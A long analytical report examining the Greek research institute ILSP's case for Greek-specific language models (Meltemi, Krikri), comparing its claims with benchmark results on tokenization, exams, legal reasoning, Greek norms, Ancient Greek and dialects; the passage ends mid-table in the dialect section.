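# The case for Greek-specific language models made by Greece's Institute for Language and Speech Processing

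## ILSP, its Greek models and the reasons it gives for them

The Institute for Language and Speech Processing (ILSP) is a public research institute in Athens, part of the Athena Research Center. In 2024 it released Meltemi, the first open large language model for Greek, and in 2025 a successor, Krikri. It argues publicly that Greek should not have to rely on multilingual systems that foreign companies build mainly from English text. Since 2023 it has given several reasons, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

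According to Greek News Agenda's *Meltemi, the first Greek Large Language Model*, ILSP began in 1985 as a small team of linguists and computer scientists working on EUROTRA, a machine translation project. It became an independent research institute in 1991 and joined Athena in 2003. ILSP's *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists 140 people and 57 active projects, in fields including Greek dialects, ancient textiles and water monitoring. Regular public funding provides 17% of its income and competitive funding, mostly EU research grants, provides the other 83%, so ILSP has a financial stake in the case it makes for Greek language models.

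### What kind of models these are

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. During training, the network gives every possible next token in a passage a probability, then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the token that actually followed slightly more likely. Meltemi has 7 billion parameters and Krikri has 8 billion.

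For each model, ILSP took a base model that somebody else had trained and continued training it on new text, most of it Greek. Researchers call this continual pretraining. Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Krikri* that this method lets developers keep the base model's general abilities and avoid the "prohibitive cost of training from scratch".

In *Meltemi*, Voukoutis, Roussis and colleagues (2024) describe adding Greek tokens to the base model's vocabulary and first training only the entries for those tokens, with the rest of the network held fixed. They then trained the whole network on a mixture of Greek text, English text and translated sentence pairs. The English text was meant to guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network suddenly trained only on Greek can lose much of what it learned before. Finally, they trained the model on pairs of better and worse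 answers to produce the chat version, Meltemi 7B Instruct.

A model made in this way inherits limits from its base model, as Roussis and colleagues acknowledge for Meltemi. Both base models came from companies outside Greece, Mistral 7B from the French firm Mistral AI and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta in the United States.

Both Greek models have open weights: ILSP published the trained parameters, so others can download them, run the models on their own machines and adapt them within the terms of the licence. Users of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 send text to the company's servers and get an answer back, without access to the model's parameters. Most frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, are closed.

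### The releases

The model card for a later ILSP release, *Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct-v1.5*, dates Meltemi 7B to 26 March 2024. Athena Research Center announced the model publicly two days later in *Athena proudly announces the launch of Meltemi!* (2024), which put the training corpus at 28.5 billion tokens. That seems to have been the Greek share alone, since Greek News Agenda gives a total of about 40 billion, including 10.5 billion tokens of English and 600 million of parallel Greek and English text. The reported figures later rose, possibly because the corpus had grown. In July 2024, Voukoutis and colleagues gave the size of the Greek corpus as 40 billion tokens in their abstract, but listed 43.4 billion Greek tokens out of a total of 54.6 billion in the body of the paper.

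ILSP chose International Greek Language Day, 9 February 2025, to launch Llama-Krikri-8B. The launch notice, *Celebrating International Greek Language Day* (2025), lists its main advances over Meltemi: it can take in 128,000 tokens at once, up from 8,000, it writes better Greek and better computer code, and it can process Ancient Greek and polytonic text, the older spelling with several accents and breathings. Its training text included 56.7 billion Greek tokens. The name Krikri refers to a wild goat of Crete.

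Several variants have appeared since. Version 1.5 of the chat model is better at Greek conversation than the first version, which remains stronger at following exact instructions. In its report for 2025, ILSP lists Krikri Chat, a "Thinking Preview" that reasons step by step in Greek before answering, and VOX-KRIKRI, which combines speech and text. Another model is in preparation under Pharos, a Greek AI programme funded by European and state money, according to Euro2day's *Τα 35 χρόνια του ΙΕΛ και η επόμενη ημέρα στην έρευνα* (2026).

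### 2023: capable models were closed

ILSP's *Towards an OSS LLM for Greek* (OSS stands for open-source software) is a set of slides from 28 June 2023, nine months before Meltemi. One slide gives the motivation as four headings without further text: data privacy and security, dependency and customization, cost and scalability, and access and availability.

The arguments behind such headings are familiar. A hospital that sends patient records to an outside company's model has to trust that company with them. A firm that builds a product on the model can adapt it only as far as the provider allows, and its bill grows with use. If the provider withdraws the service, the product stops working. None of these arguments concerns how well a model handles Greek, and most would also apply in an English-speaking country.

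On the next slide, ILSP observed that the open multilingual models of the time had been trained on little Greek data, as with BLOOM and Pythia, or none, as with Meta's first LLaMA. Models like GPT-4, it said, "seem to perform well on Greek data, but are not open". This left Greek without a capable open model in 2023. ILSP worded its remark about GPT-4 as an impression, and another slide in the same set notes that no evaluation datasets for Greek existed yet.

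The team later told the newspaper *Kathimerini* how the project began. Athena Research Center's *The team behind Meltemi talks to "Kathimerini"* (2024) presents the initial challenge as a question, "If not us, then who?" Nasos Katsamanis, ILSP's deputy director, recalled that visiting colleagues from the United States had asked what the institute was doing for Greek. At about the same time, a well-known figure in the field asked on Twitter whether Athena would "finally produce a Greek language model".

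Voukoutis and colleagues give the economic reasoning behind this point about responsibility. Training a model takes a lot of computing power and work on data, so developers have favoured languages like English and Chinese, which have enough users to justify the investment. Greek has about 15 million speakers, according to an estimate ILSP researcher Georgios Paraskevopoulos gave *Kathimerini*. If developers choose languages by market size, those abroad have little reason to build a model for Greek. But ILSP's own remark about GPT-4 suggests that a company may serve Greek tolerably well without setting out to.

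### 2024 and 2025: language and culture come to the front

Once ILSP had a model to present, its main argument for Greek-specific models became the poor coverage of Greek in existing ones. The announcement of Meltemi opens with the complaint that large language models are impressive only in languages with plenty of text, especially English, and that open models underperform in Greek for lack of training data. Athena Research Center also returned to the older theme, writing that work of this kind gives local communities "alternatives to commercial, siloed solutions" and control over how they develop models.

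Voukoutis and colleagues added a strategic argument and a cultural one. They compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s, which was still a novelty but was becoming a utility, and concluded that local planners should plan for native models. They also hoped for open models that "take into account cultural aspects, local laws and customs". A year later, Roussis and colleagues justified Krikri in much the same terms, saying that Greek had received little attention despite its complexity, heritage and historical importance.

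ILSP's director, Vassilis Katsouros, made the case more urgently in interviews. He told *Kathimerini* in 2024 that the institute was there to support "the digital survival of the Greek language". He repeated the phrase on television the next year and said Greek needed to be on an equal footing in the new technology (Athena Research Center, *Director of ILSP Mr. Vasilis Katsouros on Action 24*, 2025). He is presumably worried that the technology will work worse in Greek, not that Greeks will stop speaking the language.

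His colleagues gave reasons why Greek might need more help than its number of speakers alone suggests. Prokopis Prokopidis said the alphabet makes it harder for a model to carry over what it has learned from other languages. Paraskevopoulos said developers can adapt a Spanish model to Portuguese, or a Russian one to Bulgarian, but Greek has no close relative, and the team had to work "from the scratch". Greek News Agenda prints that phrase without comment, but it can only refer to the data, since the network itself came from Mistral AI.

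The practical motives of 2023 still applied in 2025. Athena Research Center's *Llama-Krikri* (2025) promotes the model as one that companies and universities can customise without "the high costs and restrictions of commercial models". In an interview that spring, summarised in Athena Research Center's *Greek Language Models* (2025), Katsouros said that Krikri is also light enough for small and medium-sized firms.

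But the emphasis had changed by the launch of Krikri, when ILSP presented the model as a way to strengthen the presence of Greek in the digital age and to connect linguistic heritage with new technology. Roussis and colleagues wrote of preserving linguistic diversity and widening access to AI. The launch notice and the paper's introduction both mention heritage, which was not among the 2023 headings. Neither gives privacy or dependence on a provider as a reason, though both were among those headings.

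ILSP also widened its criticism to more models. In 2023 and 2024 it criticized the Greek of open models, which was consistent with what it had conceded about GPT-4. By 2026 it was criticizing general models of every kind. In Athena Research Center's *Vassilis Katsouros on ERT discussing Artificial Intelligence and Greek language models* (2026), the director says that a model without sufficient knowledge in a given language may invent information or bring in elements from other languages. He also says that knowledge passes from one language to another in training, which is why ILSP used English text alongside Greek. These claims can both be true, but the more useful knowledge a model carries over from English, the less it loses by being trained on little Greek.

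### Who speaks of sovereignty

Sovereignty here means a country's ability to decide for itself how it builds, runs and changes the AI it relies on, and to keep that AI available. ILSP expressed this idea from the start, using the terms "dependency" in 2023 and "control" in 2024, but the word "sovereignty" does not appear in the 2023 slides, the paper on Meltemi or the launch notices of either model.

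Appeals to sovereignty are common by 2026, and ILSP makes them too. In the annual report, Katsouros writes of technologies that "strengthen Europe's digital sovereignty", and elsewhere in the report ILSP describes itself as a driver of "European AI sovereignty". On the ERT programme, Katsouros included Greece in the argument, saying that both Europe and Greece need their own models and infrastructure to strengthen their autonomy. *The Hellenic Parliament's Approach to Digital Sovereignty*, a note he wrote with Fitsilis, Kamilaki and colleagues, presents linking the Greek parliament to Pharos as a way to strengthen digital sovereignty.

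ILSP's parent body, Athena Research Center, makes the national argument most plainly. Its president, Ioannis Emiris, tied Greek models to "the country's digital sovereignty" in an interview reported in Athena Research Center's *TO VIMA* (2026). Three days earlier, in Athena Research Center's *When Technology Speaks Greek. All Kinds of Greek* (2026), the centre had called the development of Meltemi and Krikri a matter of "technological autonomy and cultural sovereignty", with ChatGPT as its example of a model based on English. The development minister, Takis Theodorikakos, took up the cause at ILSP's 35th anniversary in November 2026. Παπαδόπουλος (2026), in *Θεοδωρικάκος*, quotes him as saying that Greece cannot content itself with importing and using technologies that others create. His argument rested on national identity and values, unlike the 2023 arguments about privacy and running costs.

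ILSP objects to leaving Greek to models that Greeks have no part in making, not to multilingual models as such. It supplies Greek data and tests to LLMs4EU, a project that adapts European multilingual models, and Katsouros has said that one aim is for Greek to be "represented in open multilingual LLMs for Europe". He was already calling for a national alliance for the Greek language alongside the European one in June 2024, according to Athena Research Center's *Digital Readiness of the Greek Language* (2024).

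### The case as four claims

ILSP's reasons come down to four claims, about language, culture, control and open access. Each holds only if general models fall short on that point and a Greek model does better.

The language argument is that general models read and write Greek worse than they should because they were trained on so little of it. This supports building a Greek model only if further training on Greek makes up much of the shortfall without weakening the base model's existing abilities.

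Culture needs separate treatment because a model can produce faultless Greek and still contain little information about Greek law, schooling or customs. ILSP assumes that general models have these gaps and may fill them with material from elsewhere. It also assumes that training on Greek texts supplies the missing information, and that a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can hold enough of it to be useful.

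The claim about control concerns who has power over a model more than what the model can do. Whoever runs a model decides what happens to users' data, when the model changes and whether it stays available. ILSP holds that Greek institutions have too little say in these decisions when the providers are foreign companies. A Greek model has to give them more say, even though ILSP built both of its own on foreign base models.

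Open access is the oldest of the four reasons. Researchers, schools and small firms need a model they can obtain, adapt and afford, and in 2023 the models that seemed good at Greek were closed. An open Greek model would meet that need, but this is a reason to prefer a specifically Greek model only if no open multilingual model serves the same users equally well.

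## How well general models represent Greek, and what Greek training adds

When ILSP complains that general models underrepresent Greek, it can mean that developers trained the models on little Greek text, or that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, cuts Greek into too many pieces. Scarce Greek text tends to cause the second problem too, because developers fit a tokenizer's vocabulary to sample text, and only strings that occur often in the sample get their own tokens. Outsiders can measure how a tokenizer handles Greek, but they usually have to guess how much Greek text a model was trained on.

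### Greek in the training text

Mistral AI has published nothing about Mistral 7B's training data, and Meta has published little about what is in Llama 3.1's. Roussis and colleagues infer that Greek was "only a tiny fraction" of Llama's data because the model struggles to write coherent Greek. That is plausible, but since they infer the scarce data from the bad Greek, they can't also use it to prove that scarce data caused the bad Greek. A tiny fraction may still be a lot of text, since one percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, more than the 56.7 billion Greek tokens ILSP collected for Krikri.

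Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, offer firmer evidence that the amount of text matters. They had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, for example describing a word without using certain related words. The score, out of 100, combines how often a model finished a game by the rules with how well it did. The seven open-weight models generally did better in languages with more text on the public web (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean exactly the same order). For the two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation was close to zero. Scarce web text therefore seems to hold back open models, the kind ILSP first complained about, while the big companies seem to have overcome this.

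### How tokenizers split Greek words

The usual measure of a tokenizer's efficiency is fertility, the average number of tokens it uses per word. ILSP measured it on Greek and English collections of about two million words each. The figures below come from Voukoutis and colleagues and Roussis and colleagues.

| Tokenizer | Tokens per Greek word | Tokens per English word | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
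| Mistral 7B | 6.80 | 1.49 | 32,000 |
| Meltemi 7B | 1.52 | 1.44 | 61,362 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.73 | 1.33 | 128,000 |
| Krikri 8B | 1.65 | 1.33 | 149,248 |

Mistral's tokenizer averaged 6.80 tokens per Greek word, so it must have been splitting Greek more or less letter by letter. Roussis and colleagues describe Llama's tokenizer in the same way, but it averaged 2.73 tokens per word, so that description can't be true of most words. Because Llama's tokenizer was already far better at Greek, ILSP had less to gain by improving it.

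Krikri's tokenizer still needs about 40% fewer tokens for Greek than Llama's, with a text of 1,000 words taking about 1,650 tokens instead of 2,730. If a provider charges by the token and the price per token stays the same, the bill also falls by about 40%. *The African Language Tax* (2026) likewise treats cost as proportional to the number of tokens in its calculations for African languages. Krikri's tokenizer also speeds up answers, because a model writes one token at a time and an answer of the same length takes fewer steps. A limit of 128,000 tokens holds about 47,000 words of Greek with Llama's tokenizer and about 78,000 with Krikri's. In an example from ILSP, a single Greek sentence takes 19 tokens with Llama 3, 17 with GPT-4o and 9 with Krikri.

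Newer general models have not closed this gap. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, ran six tokenizers on translations of the same texts and found an average of 3.09 tokens per word for Greek, against 1.23 for English. Only Maltese did slightly worse. The Greek average is raised by Alibaba's Qwen3 tokenizer, which needs 5.73 tokens per word. The other five average about 2.6, and the best of them, Llama 4 Maverick's, needs 2.29. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,000 entries, more than Krikri's, but a larger vocabulary helps Greek only if the developers give enough of the entries to Greek.

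Hakimov and colleagues put Greek in a group of European languages that take 2.6 to 3.1 tokens per word on the models of 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 uses about 50% more tokens per word than the median model across languages. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the tokenizer of the recent Claude models is less efficient than its predecessor even in English. These studies used different texts from ILSP's, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but ILSP's complaint about efficiency holds because no general tokenizer comes near Krikri's 1.65 tokens per word.

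It is less clear how much the extra tokens in Greek cost users. Hakimov and colleagues paid $34.70 to run their games in Greek on GPT-5.4 and $24.70 in English. That is a difference of 40%, although the bill should double if Greek takes twice as many tokens. Much of the text in these games is probably grids, labels and other material that isn't ordinary Greek. The choice of model affects the cost far more. The same set of Greek games cost $50.40 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 72 cents on Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, although Gemma also scored much lower. Someone who mainly wants to spend less on Greek can save more by switching to a cheaper general model than by switching to a better tokenizer.

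Roussis and colleagues also say that more compact text helps a model perform better, but the evidence for that is weak. *The Token Tax* (2025), which compares fertility with accuracy for ten models, cautions that the correlation between them may not be causal, since a language with a poor tokenizer usually has little training data as well. Among ILSP's own models, Meltemi is weaker than Krikri even though it has the lowest Greek fertility in the table above.

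### How ILSP adapted Llama

For Krikri, ILSP followed the plan it had used for Meltemi, with more stages and more data. It first expanded the vocabulary, collecting sentences from five kinds of text and adding tokens for each in turn until fertility, the average number of tokens per word, stopped falling much for that kind of text. Of the 20,992 new tokens, 15,000 went to general Greek, 4,000 to legal texts, 1,000 to science, 500 to literature and 492 to Ancient Greek. Fertility fell from 2.82 to 1.54 on legal texts and from 3.77 to 2.15 on Ancient Greek.

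The model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns during training. A token added afterwards has no learned embedding, so ILSP had to choose a starting one. Rather than use random numbers, it averaged the embeddings of the pieces into which Llama's old tokenizer would have split the new token. As with Meltemi, the team first trained only the new embeddings, here on 5 billion tokens of text.

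The team then trained the whole network on 110 billion tokens, of which 60% were Greek and 23% English, with the rest made up of translated texts, mathematics and code. The early mixture was closer to what Llama had presumably been trained on, with more English and simpler Greek texts. The share of Greek then rose, and the texts became more varied and difficult. At intervals the team returned to short stretches of good English or code as a further guard against catastrophic forgetting.

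The short last stage used 3.5 billion tokens of text that the team had selected for quality, plus 189 million tokens of synthetic questions and answers with the reasoning written out. In the published version of the paper, Roussis and colleagues state that Gemma 2 27B, a general model from Google, generated the synthetic data.

ILSP tested Krikri after each stage of training, on six tests in Greek and six in English. The Greek average rose from Llama's 48.7 to 57.4 after the main training, then to 58.0 with the selected texts and 59.5 with the synthetic questions. The English average fell from 66.2 to 62.2 during the main training, despite ILSP's precautions, then rose to 63.4 with the selected texts and 67.0 with the synthetic questions. ILSP can fairly say that Krikri improved in Greek without getting worse in English, but ILSP needed Gemma's help to achieve this. Some of the gain from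 the synthetic questions may come from practice at answering questions, since the tests consist mostly of questions.

### What the gains over Llama show

The 10.8-point increase in Greek is large, and all six tests show a gain. But ILSP produced four of the tests by machine translation from English, covering science, general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and popular misconceptions, and people corrected the translation only for the last of these. Human translators produced a fifth test, on reading comprehension. Only the sixth, a set of questions from past medical exams, was originally in Greek. It showed the biggest gain, with Krikri's base version scoring 53.8% against Llama's 33.4%. The translated tests may therefore understate what Greek training adds, or the medical result may owe something to the extra weight ILSP deliberately gave medical texts in the training mixture. *GreekMMLU*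 (2026), which uses questions written in Greek, also has Krikri's base version about ten points ahead of Llama's, so the improvement is not just a product of translation.

All of these results compare Krikri with a small model that was poor at Greek to begin with, so they show that Greek training can correct that weakness, but not that large multilingual models handle Greek badly. Some of the evidence that they don't comes from ILSP itself. It used Gemma 2 27B to rewrite Greek answers for training the chat version of Krikri, and it filtered training examples with a scoring model, also built on Gemma 2, that Roussis and colleagues describe as "known for Greek accuracy". ILSP probably would not have used a general model to help train Krikri if it had thought that model's Greek was bad.

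Meltemi was made by training Mistral on Greek. Voukoutis and colleagues reported in 2024 that this training raised Mistral's average on the Greek tests by 20.2 points and lowered its English performance by 6 points. By the time ILSP tested Krikri, a newer general model of about the same size had caught up. Llama 3.1, with no Greek adaptation, averaged 48.7 in Greek, compared with 47.9 for Meltemi's updated version.

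With larger models, the difference between Greek and English can nearly disappear. In the dialogue games, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 in Greek and 91.8 in English. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped further, from 84.4 in English to 75.5 in Greek. Open models varied widely. Mistral Large 3 fell from 54.6 in English to 34.7 in Greek, but GLM-5.2, a Chinese model and the strongest of the seven, scored higher in Greek (69.9) than in English (65.6). Greek was its best result in any official EU language. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, so small differences mean little, and they did not test Krikri. Still, these scores give little support to the claim that general models as a class neglect Greek.

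The game results are still compatible with ILSP's case for Greek-specific models, because a program scores the games by checking whether the players followed the rules and reached the goal. A model could do both in clumsy or ungrammatical Greek.

### A test of Greek inflection

Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) test grammar directly in *MORFES*. They work for KIEFER, an Athens company that makes its own Greek models. KIEFER shares ILSP's view that training data underrepresents Greek, according to Naftemporiki's *Tech firm KIEFER launches Greek language 27 billion parameter AI model*.

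Greek nouns, adjectives and verbs change their endings, and often their stems and stress, according to their role in the sentence. The past tense of *paralamváno* ("receive"), for instance, is *parélava*, with a different stem and the stress in a different place. A verb has around a hundred forms. MORFES tests these changes with 500 items, 300 of them on verbs. Half require one form and half require a whole set, such as all six persons of a tense. The team preferred uncommon words, so that a model would have to apply the rule rather than repeat a form it had often seen.

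Each item comes in two versions. In one, the model chooses among four very similar forms. In the other, it must write the answer itself, with the accent in the right place, and an item counts only if every form in it is correct.

| Model | Parameters | Chose correctly (%) | Wrote correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 (KIEFER) | 27 billion | 91.2 | 84.0 |
| Sophea-Titan-1 (KIEFER) | 27 billion | 84.2 | 71.4 |
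| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 81.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 64.0 | 52.6 |
| EuroLLM | 22 billion | 83.6 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 77.4 | 35.0 |
| Krikri | 8 billion | 81.6 | 30.2 |
| Meltemi | 7 billion | 76.8 | 13.6 |

Krikri chooses the right form about as often as Qwen3.6, a general model more than three times its size, but writes it less than half as often. Perros and colleagues suggest that the Greek models may have memorised forms without learning the rules behind them. Size and age could explain the result just as well. Krikri comes fairly close to EuroLLM and Qwen3, which are both much larger, but the two newest general models do far better. The test also requires one form per line with no labels, and a small model may lose marks for layout rather than grammar. Since the team did not test Llama 3.1 8B, nobody can tell from these figures how much inflection Krikri learned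 from its Greek training.

A single linguist checked all the items, and KIEFER's model came first on a test KIEFER made, so the ranking at the top deserves some caution. But one comparison in the table isolates the effect of further training, because Sophea-Genesis-1 is Qwen3.6 with additional training by KIEFER. It writes 84.0% of the items correctly, compared with 63.0% for Qwen3.6. KIEFER kept the 500 test words out of that training, but part of it dealt specifically with inflection, so the 21-point gain reflects targeted practice more than general exposure to Greek. The gain is still the best sign so far that Greek training remains worthwhile when the base model is already good. It also suggests that ILSP's choice of a small base model may now limit Krikri more than any shortage of Greek text.

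## Knowledge of Greek culture and the gap to frontier models

ILSP's cultural argument covers three abilities: recalling facts about Greece, such as its history and laws; handling older and regional forms of the language, such as Ancient Greek or Cretan; and answering in line with what people in Greece find sensible, polite or offensive. Researchers have tested factual knowledge on thousands of exam questions, and Ancient Greek and the dialects in a few smaller studies. Hardly anyone has tested norms, although Athena Research Center promotes Krikri as a model that "considers cultural identity and the needs of the local market".

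### Exam questions about Greece

The largest test of factual knowledge is *GreekMMLU*, published in February 2026. It contains 21,805 multiple-choice questions, all originally in Greek, from academic, professional and government exams. They cover 45 subjects, from primary-school physics to rescue at sea. The researchers published 16,857 of the questions and withheld the rest so that developers could not train on them. Models rank almost identically on both parts, which suggests that few of them had simply memorised the published questions. But both parts come from the same exams, so a model trained on the exams themselves would do well on both.

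The team also reports a score for "Greek-specific" subjects. The paper gives history, literature, mythology, traditions and the Greek language as examples, but the captions to its detailed results describe the score as an average of history, traditions and mythology only. Some of these questions have little to do with local knowledge. One is about the identity of Aeolus, the god of the winds, which a model could have learned from English books. The 381 questions on "Greek traditions" are about food safety, baking and running a kitchen.

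The team scored open and closed models differently. For an open model, it calculated the model's probability for each possible answer and took the most likely one. Outsiders don't have full access to those probabilities for closed models, so the team asked these models for the letter of the answer and used software to extract it from the reply. A closed model can therefore lose marks for a reply the software can't read, so the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain why the closed models came out ahead.

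The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the chat versions of eight models. For the last column, the prompts began with five solved examples.

| Model | All subjects | Greek subjects | Greek subjects, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.56 | 64.75 | 71.12 |
| Meltemi 7B | 60.93 | 66.42 | 69.97 |
| Krikri 8B | 66.47 | 74.73 | 79.21 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 68.48 | 76.86 | 75.96 |
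| Gemma 3 12B | 75.31 | 82.21 | 81.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.13 | 86.99 | 86.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.75 | 92.92 | 93.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.16 | 95.44 | 93.52 |

Krikri beats Llama 3.1 8B, the model it is based on, by ten points on Greek subjects and by seven overall. The larger gain on Greek subjects suggests that the model learned facts about Greece from ILSP's training, as ILSP says it should, and didn't only get better at reading Greek. Better reading alone should have raised scores by about the same amount on every subject.

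Yet larger general models answer more questions about Greece correctly than Krikri does. Gemma 3 12B, which has 50% more parameters, scores more than seven points higher on Greek subjects when neither model is given examples. Krikri gets about one in four Greek questions wrong, while Gemini 3 Flash misses fewer than one in twenty. On exam questions, the best general models don't show the large gaps in knowledge of Greece that ILSP assumed general models have.

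EuroLLM 9B, a model from a European project, officially supports 35 languages including Greek and is about the same size as Krikri. It scores two points higher than Krikri on Greek subjects without examples and three points lower with them, so their knowledge of these subjects seems roughly equal. ILSP supports European multilingual models and may welcome this result, but the result is hard to use as an argument for a specifically Greek model.

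All eight models in the paper's table score higher on Greek subjects than overall, perhaps because the Greek questions are easier. The paper nevertheless interprets its results more favourably to ILSP, describing Greek-specific subjects as "consistently more challenging" than others, particularly for general multilingual models. Krikri and EuroLLM do improve more than most on Greek subjects, by about eight points compared with five for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2. But Llama 3.1 70B, which has no special training in Greek, also improves by almost eight.

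ILSP's director, Vassilis Katsouros, has warned that a model without enough knowledge in a language may invent information. Invented answers do less harm if the model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In the same study, Krikri's confidence tracks its accuracy closely across the exam subjects (a correlation of 0.93, against 0.74 for the general model Qwen 2.5 7B), which the authors attribute to training in Greek. However, their appendix puts the Llama 3.1 models in the same well-calibrated group, so Krikri may have inherited much of its calibration from Llama.

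### Legal reasoning

Most exam questions of this kind test recall. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, taken from the exams that Greek law graduates must pass to become lawyers. Some of the team work at Athena Research Center, ILSP's parent body. In each of the 310 questions, the model receives the facts of a case, a legal question and several chapters of legislation, about 62,000 tokens on average, and must write an answer that cites the relevant facts and articles. The team left out Meltemi because it can't take in that much text.

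Grading thousands of essays by hand would be expensive, so the team used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge. Legal experts first highlighted the passages in the official solutions that a good answer should cover. The judge then gave each answer scores out of ten for its use of the facts, its citations and its analysis.

Krikri averaged 6.24, just above the pass mark of 6. It beat Gemma 3 12B and came close to Gemma 3 27B, which scored 6.33 with more than three times as many parameters. This is one of the best results for ILSP's approach, which Chlapanis and colleagues credit to training in Greek. Krikri averaged below 6 in civil, criminal and commercial law, but passed overall because it did better in public law and on the rules of the legal profession. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.40.

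The average human candidate scored 7.78, but the official examiners gave those marks, so the comparison with the models is rough. Two lawyers graded five models, not including Krikri, by hand on the 2024 exam, and all five scored below the average candidate.

The test also supplies the relevant chapters, which a lawyer would have to find. *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026) tests this step separately, with 283 questions and 6,308 articles to search. A model that knows little Greek law may reason well about an article it is given but still be of little use in a law office.

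### ILSP's own chat comparisons

Krikri came closer to larger general models in ILSP's chatbot tests than in the exams. Roussis and colleagues translated 541 prompts into Greek from an English test of whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a given word three times. Krikri followed 67.5% of the Greek instructions, compared with 45.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 51.3% for EuroLLM 9B and 63.2% for Gemma 2 27B.

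In the Greek version of Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a fixed opponent. ILSP used GPT-4o as the judge and GPT-4o mini as the opponent, which scores 50 by definition. Krikri scored 31.8, far above Llama 3.1 8B (4.0), above Llama 3.1 70B (27.4) and almost level with Gemma 2 27B (32.2). Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, scored higher than all four, at 40.1.

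Roussis and colleagues warn that judge models tend to give higher scores to models trained on the judge's own output. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o mini partly on text from its larger models, so GPT-4o may have scored it too high. This caution is reasonable for the gap between Krikri and GPT-4o mini, but it matters less for the comparison with Gemma, which has no such known link to GPT-4o.

These results show that ILSP turned a poor Greek chatbot into a fairly good one. They are little evidence of how well it knows Greek culture, because ILSP translated the prompts from English. They also don't show that Krikri matches the strongest models. Roussis and colleagues call it competitive with models three to four times its size, but concede that larger and commercial models reason and follow instructions better and are less likely to make things up. The exam results fit that concession better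 than the claim of competitiveness, although Krikri did beat Gemma 2 27B and Aya Expanse 32B at following instructions in Greek.

### Greek norms

ILSP did try to teach Krikri some Greek norms by including hand-written examples about safety concerns and sensitivities specific to Greece in the last stage of its chat training. But it acknowledges that it did not systematically evaluate risks such as discrimination and hate speech, so nobody outside the institute can tell how well the examples worked.

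The closest thing to a public test of norms uses Reddit. Mastrokostas, Giarelis and Karacapilidis (2026), in *Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering*, collected 600 questions from Greece's largest forum on the site. They chose four relevant replies to each question and counted the one with the most votes as correct. A model therefore has to pick the answer Greek users liked best, on subjects including politics and everyday life.

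Krikri came first of eleven models with 56.5%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with 55.6% and Google's Gemma 2 9B with 54.9%. With only 600 questions, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. Reddit users also aren't typical of Greeks, and they vote for jokes and early replies as well as for good advice, although the team removed obvious sarcasm. The results show at most that Krikri judged these answers about as well as GPT-4o mini did. On questions from Greek civil-service exams, which cover law, politics and public administration, GPT-4o mini scored 75.5% and Krikri 63.7%.

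Limited evidence suggests that frontier models still make mistakes about Greece. Giarelis, Mastrokostas and Karacapilidis (2026), in *Maistros*, had GPT-5 write 2,700 questions and answers about Greek life, from food and sport to law. They had to correct factual errors, wrongly inflected words and words containing Latin letters before the data could be used to train another model. They don't report how often these errors occurred.

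### Ancient Greek and the dialects

ILSP presents Ancient Greek as one of Krikri's strengths. Roussis and colleagues tested it on 100 sentences and scored the results with BLEU, a standard metric for machine translation. BLEU counts how many of a translation's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also appear in a human translation of the same sentence. It ranges from 0 to 100 and penalises translations that are too short. A good translation that uses different words gets a low score.

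Krikri achieved a high score of 54.66 when translating Ancient into Modern Greek, and 20.41 in the other direction. But when Mavromatis, Sofianopoulos and colleagues, several of whom work at ILSP, tested the chat model on 2,000 sentence pairs in *Ancient Greek to Modern Greek Machine Translation* (2026), it scored only 8.29. Training on another 128,231 pairs raised the score to 13.16, the best of any model they tried.

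Part of the drop from 55 to 8 may come from the texts. The larger set draws on literary and biblical translations, which often depart from the original wording, and the team estimates that about 5% of the pairs don't match properly. These problems hardly seem enough to explain such a large drop. The original 100 sentences may have been unusually easy, or Krikri's training data may have included similar ones. Either way, the higher figure is a poor guide to how well Krikri translates Ancient Greek in general.

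Krikri started well ahead of older multilingual translation systems, which scored between 0.6 and 2.2. Their scores were low largely because they could not process many of the accented letters. Neither study compared Krikri with Llama 3.1 or a frontier model, so the size of any advantage over them is unknown. Mavromatis and colleagues relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and repair badly matched pairs of ancient and modern sentences, which suggests that it handles both forms of Greek reasonably well.

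In *GRDD+*, Chatzikyriakidis, Papadakis and colleagues (2025) compared Krikri directly with frontier models on the dialects, and Krikri did badly. They asked models for seven short texts, mostly stories, in each of four dialects. Native speakers rated the results from 1 (not the dialect at all) to 5 (as good as a native speaker). "Tuned" models in the table had extra training on 20,116 dialect passages.

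| Model | Cretan | Cypriot | Pontic | Northern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Krikri 8B | 1.28 | 1.95 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 3.20 | 3.51 | 2.86 | 3.10 |
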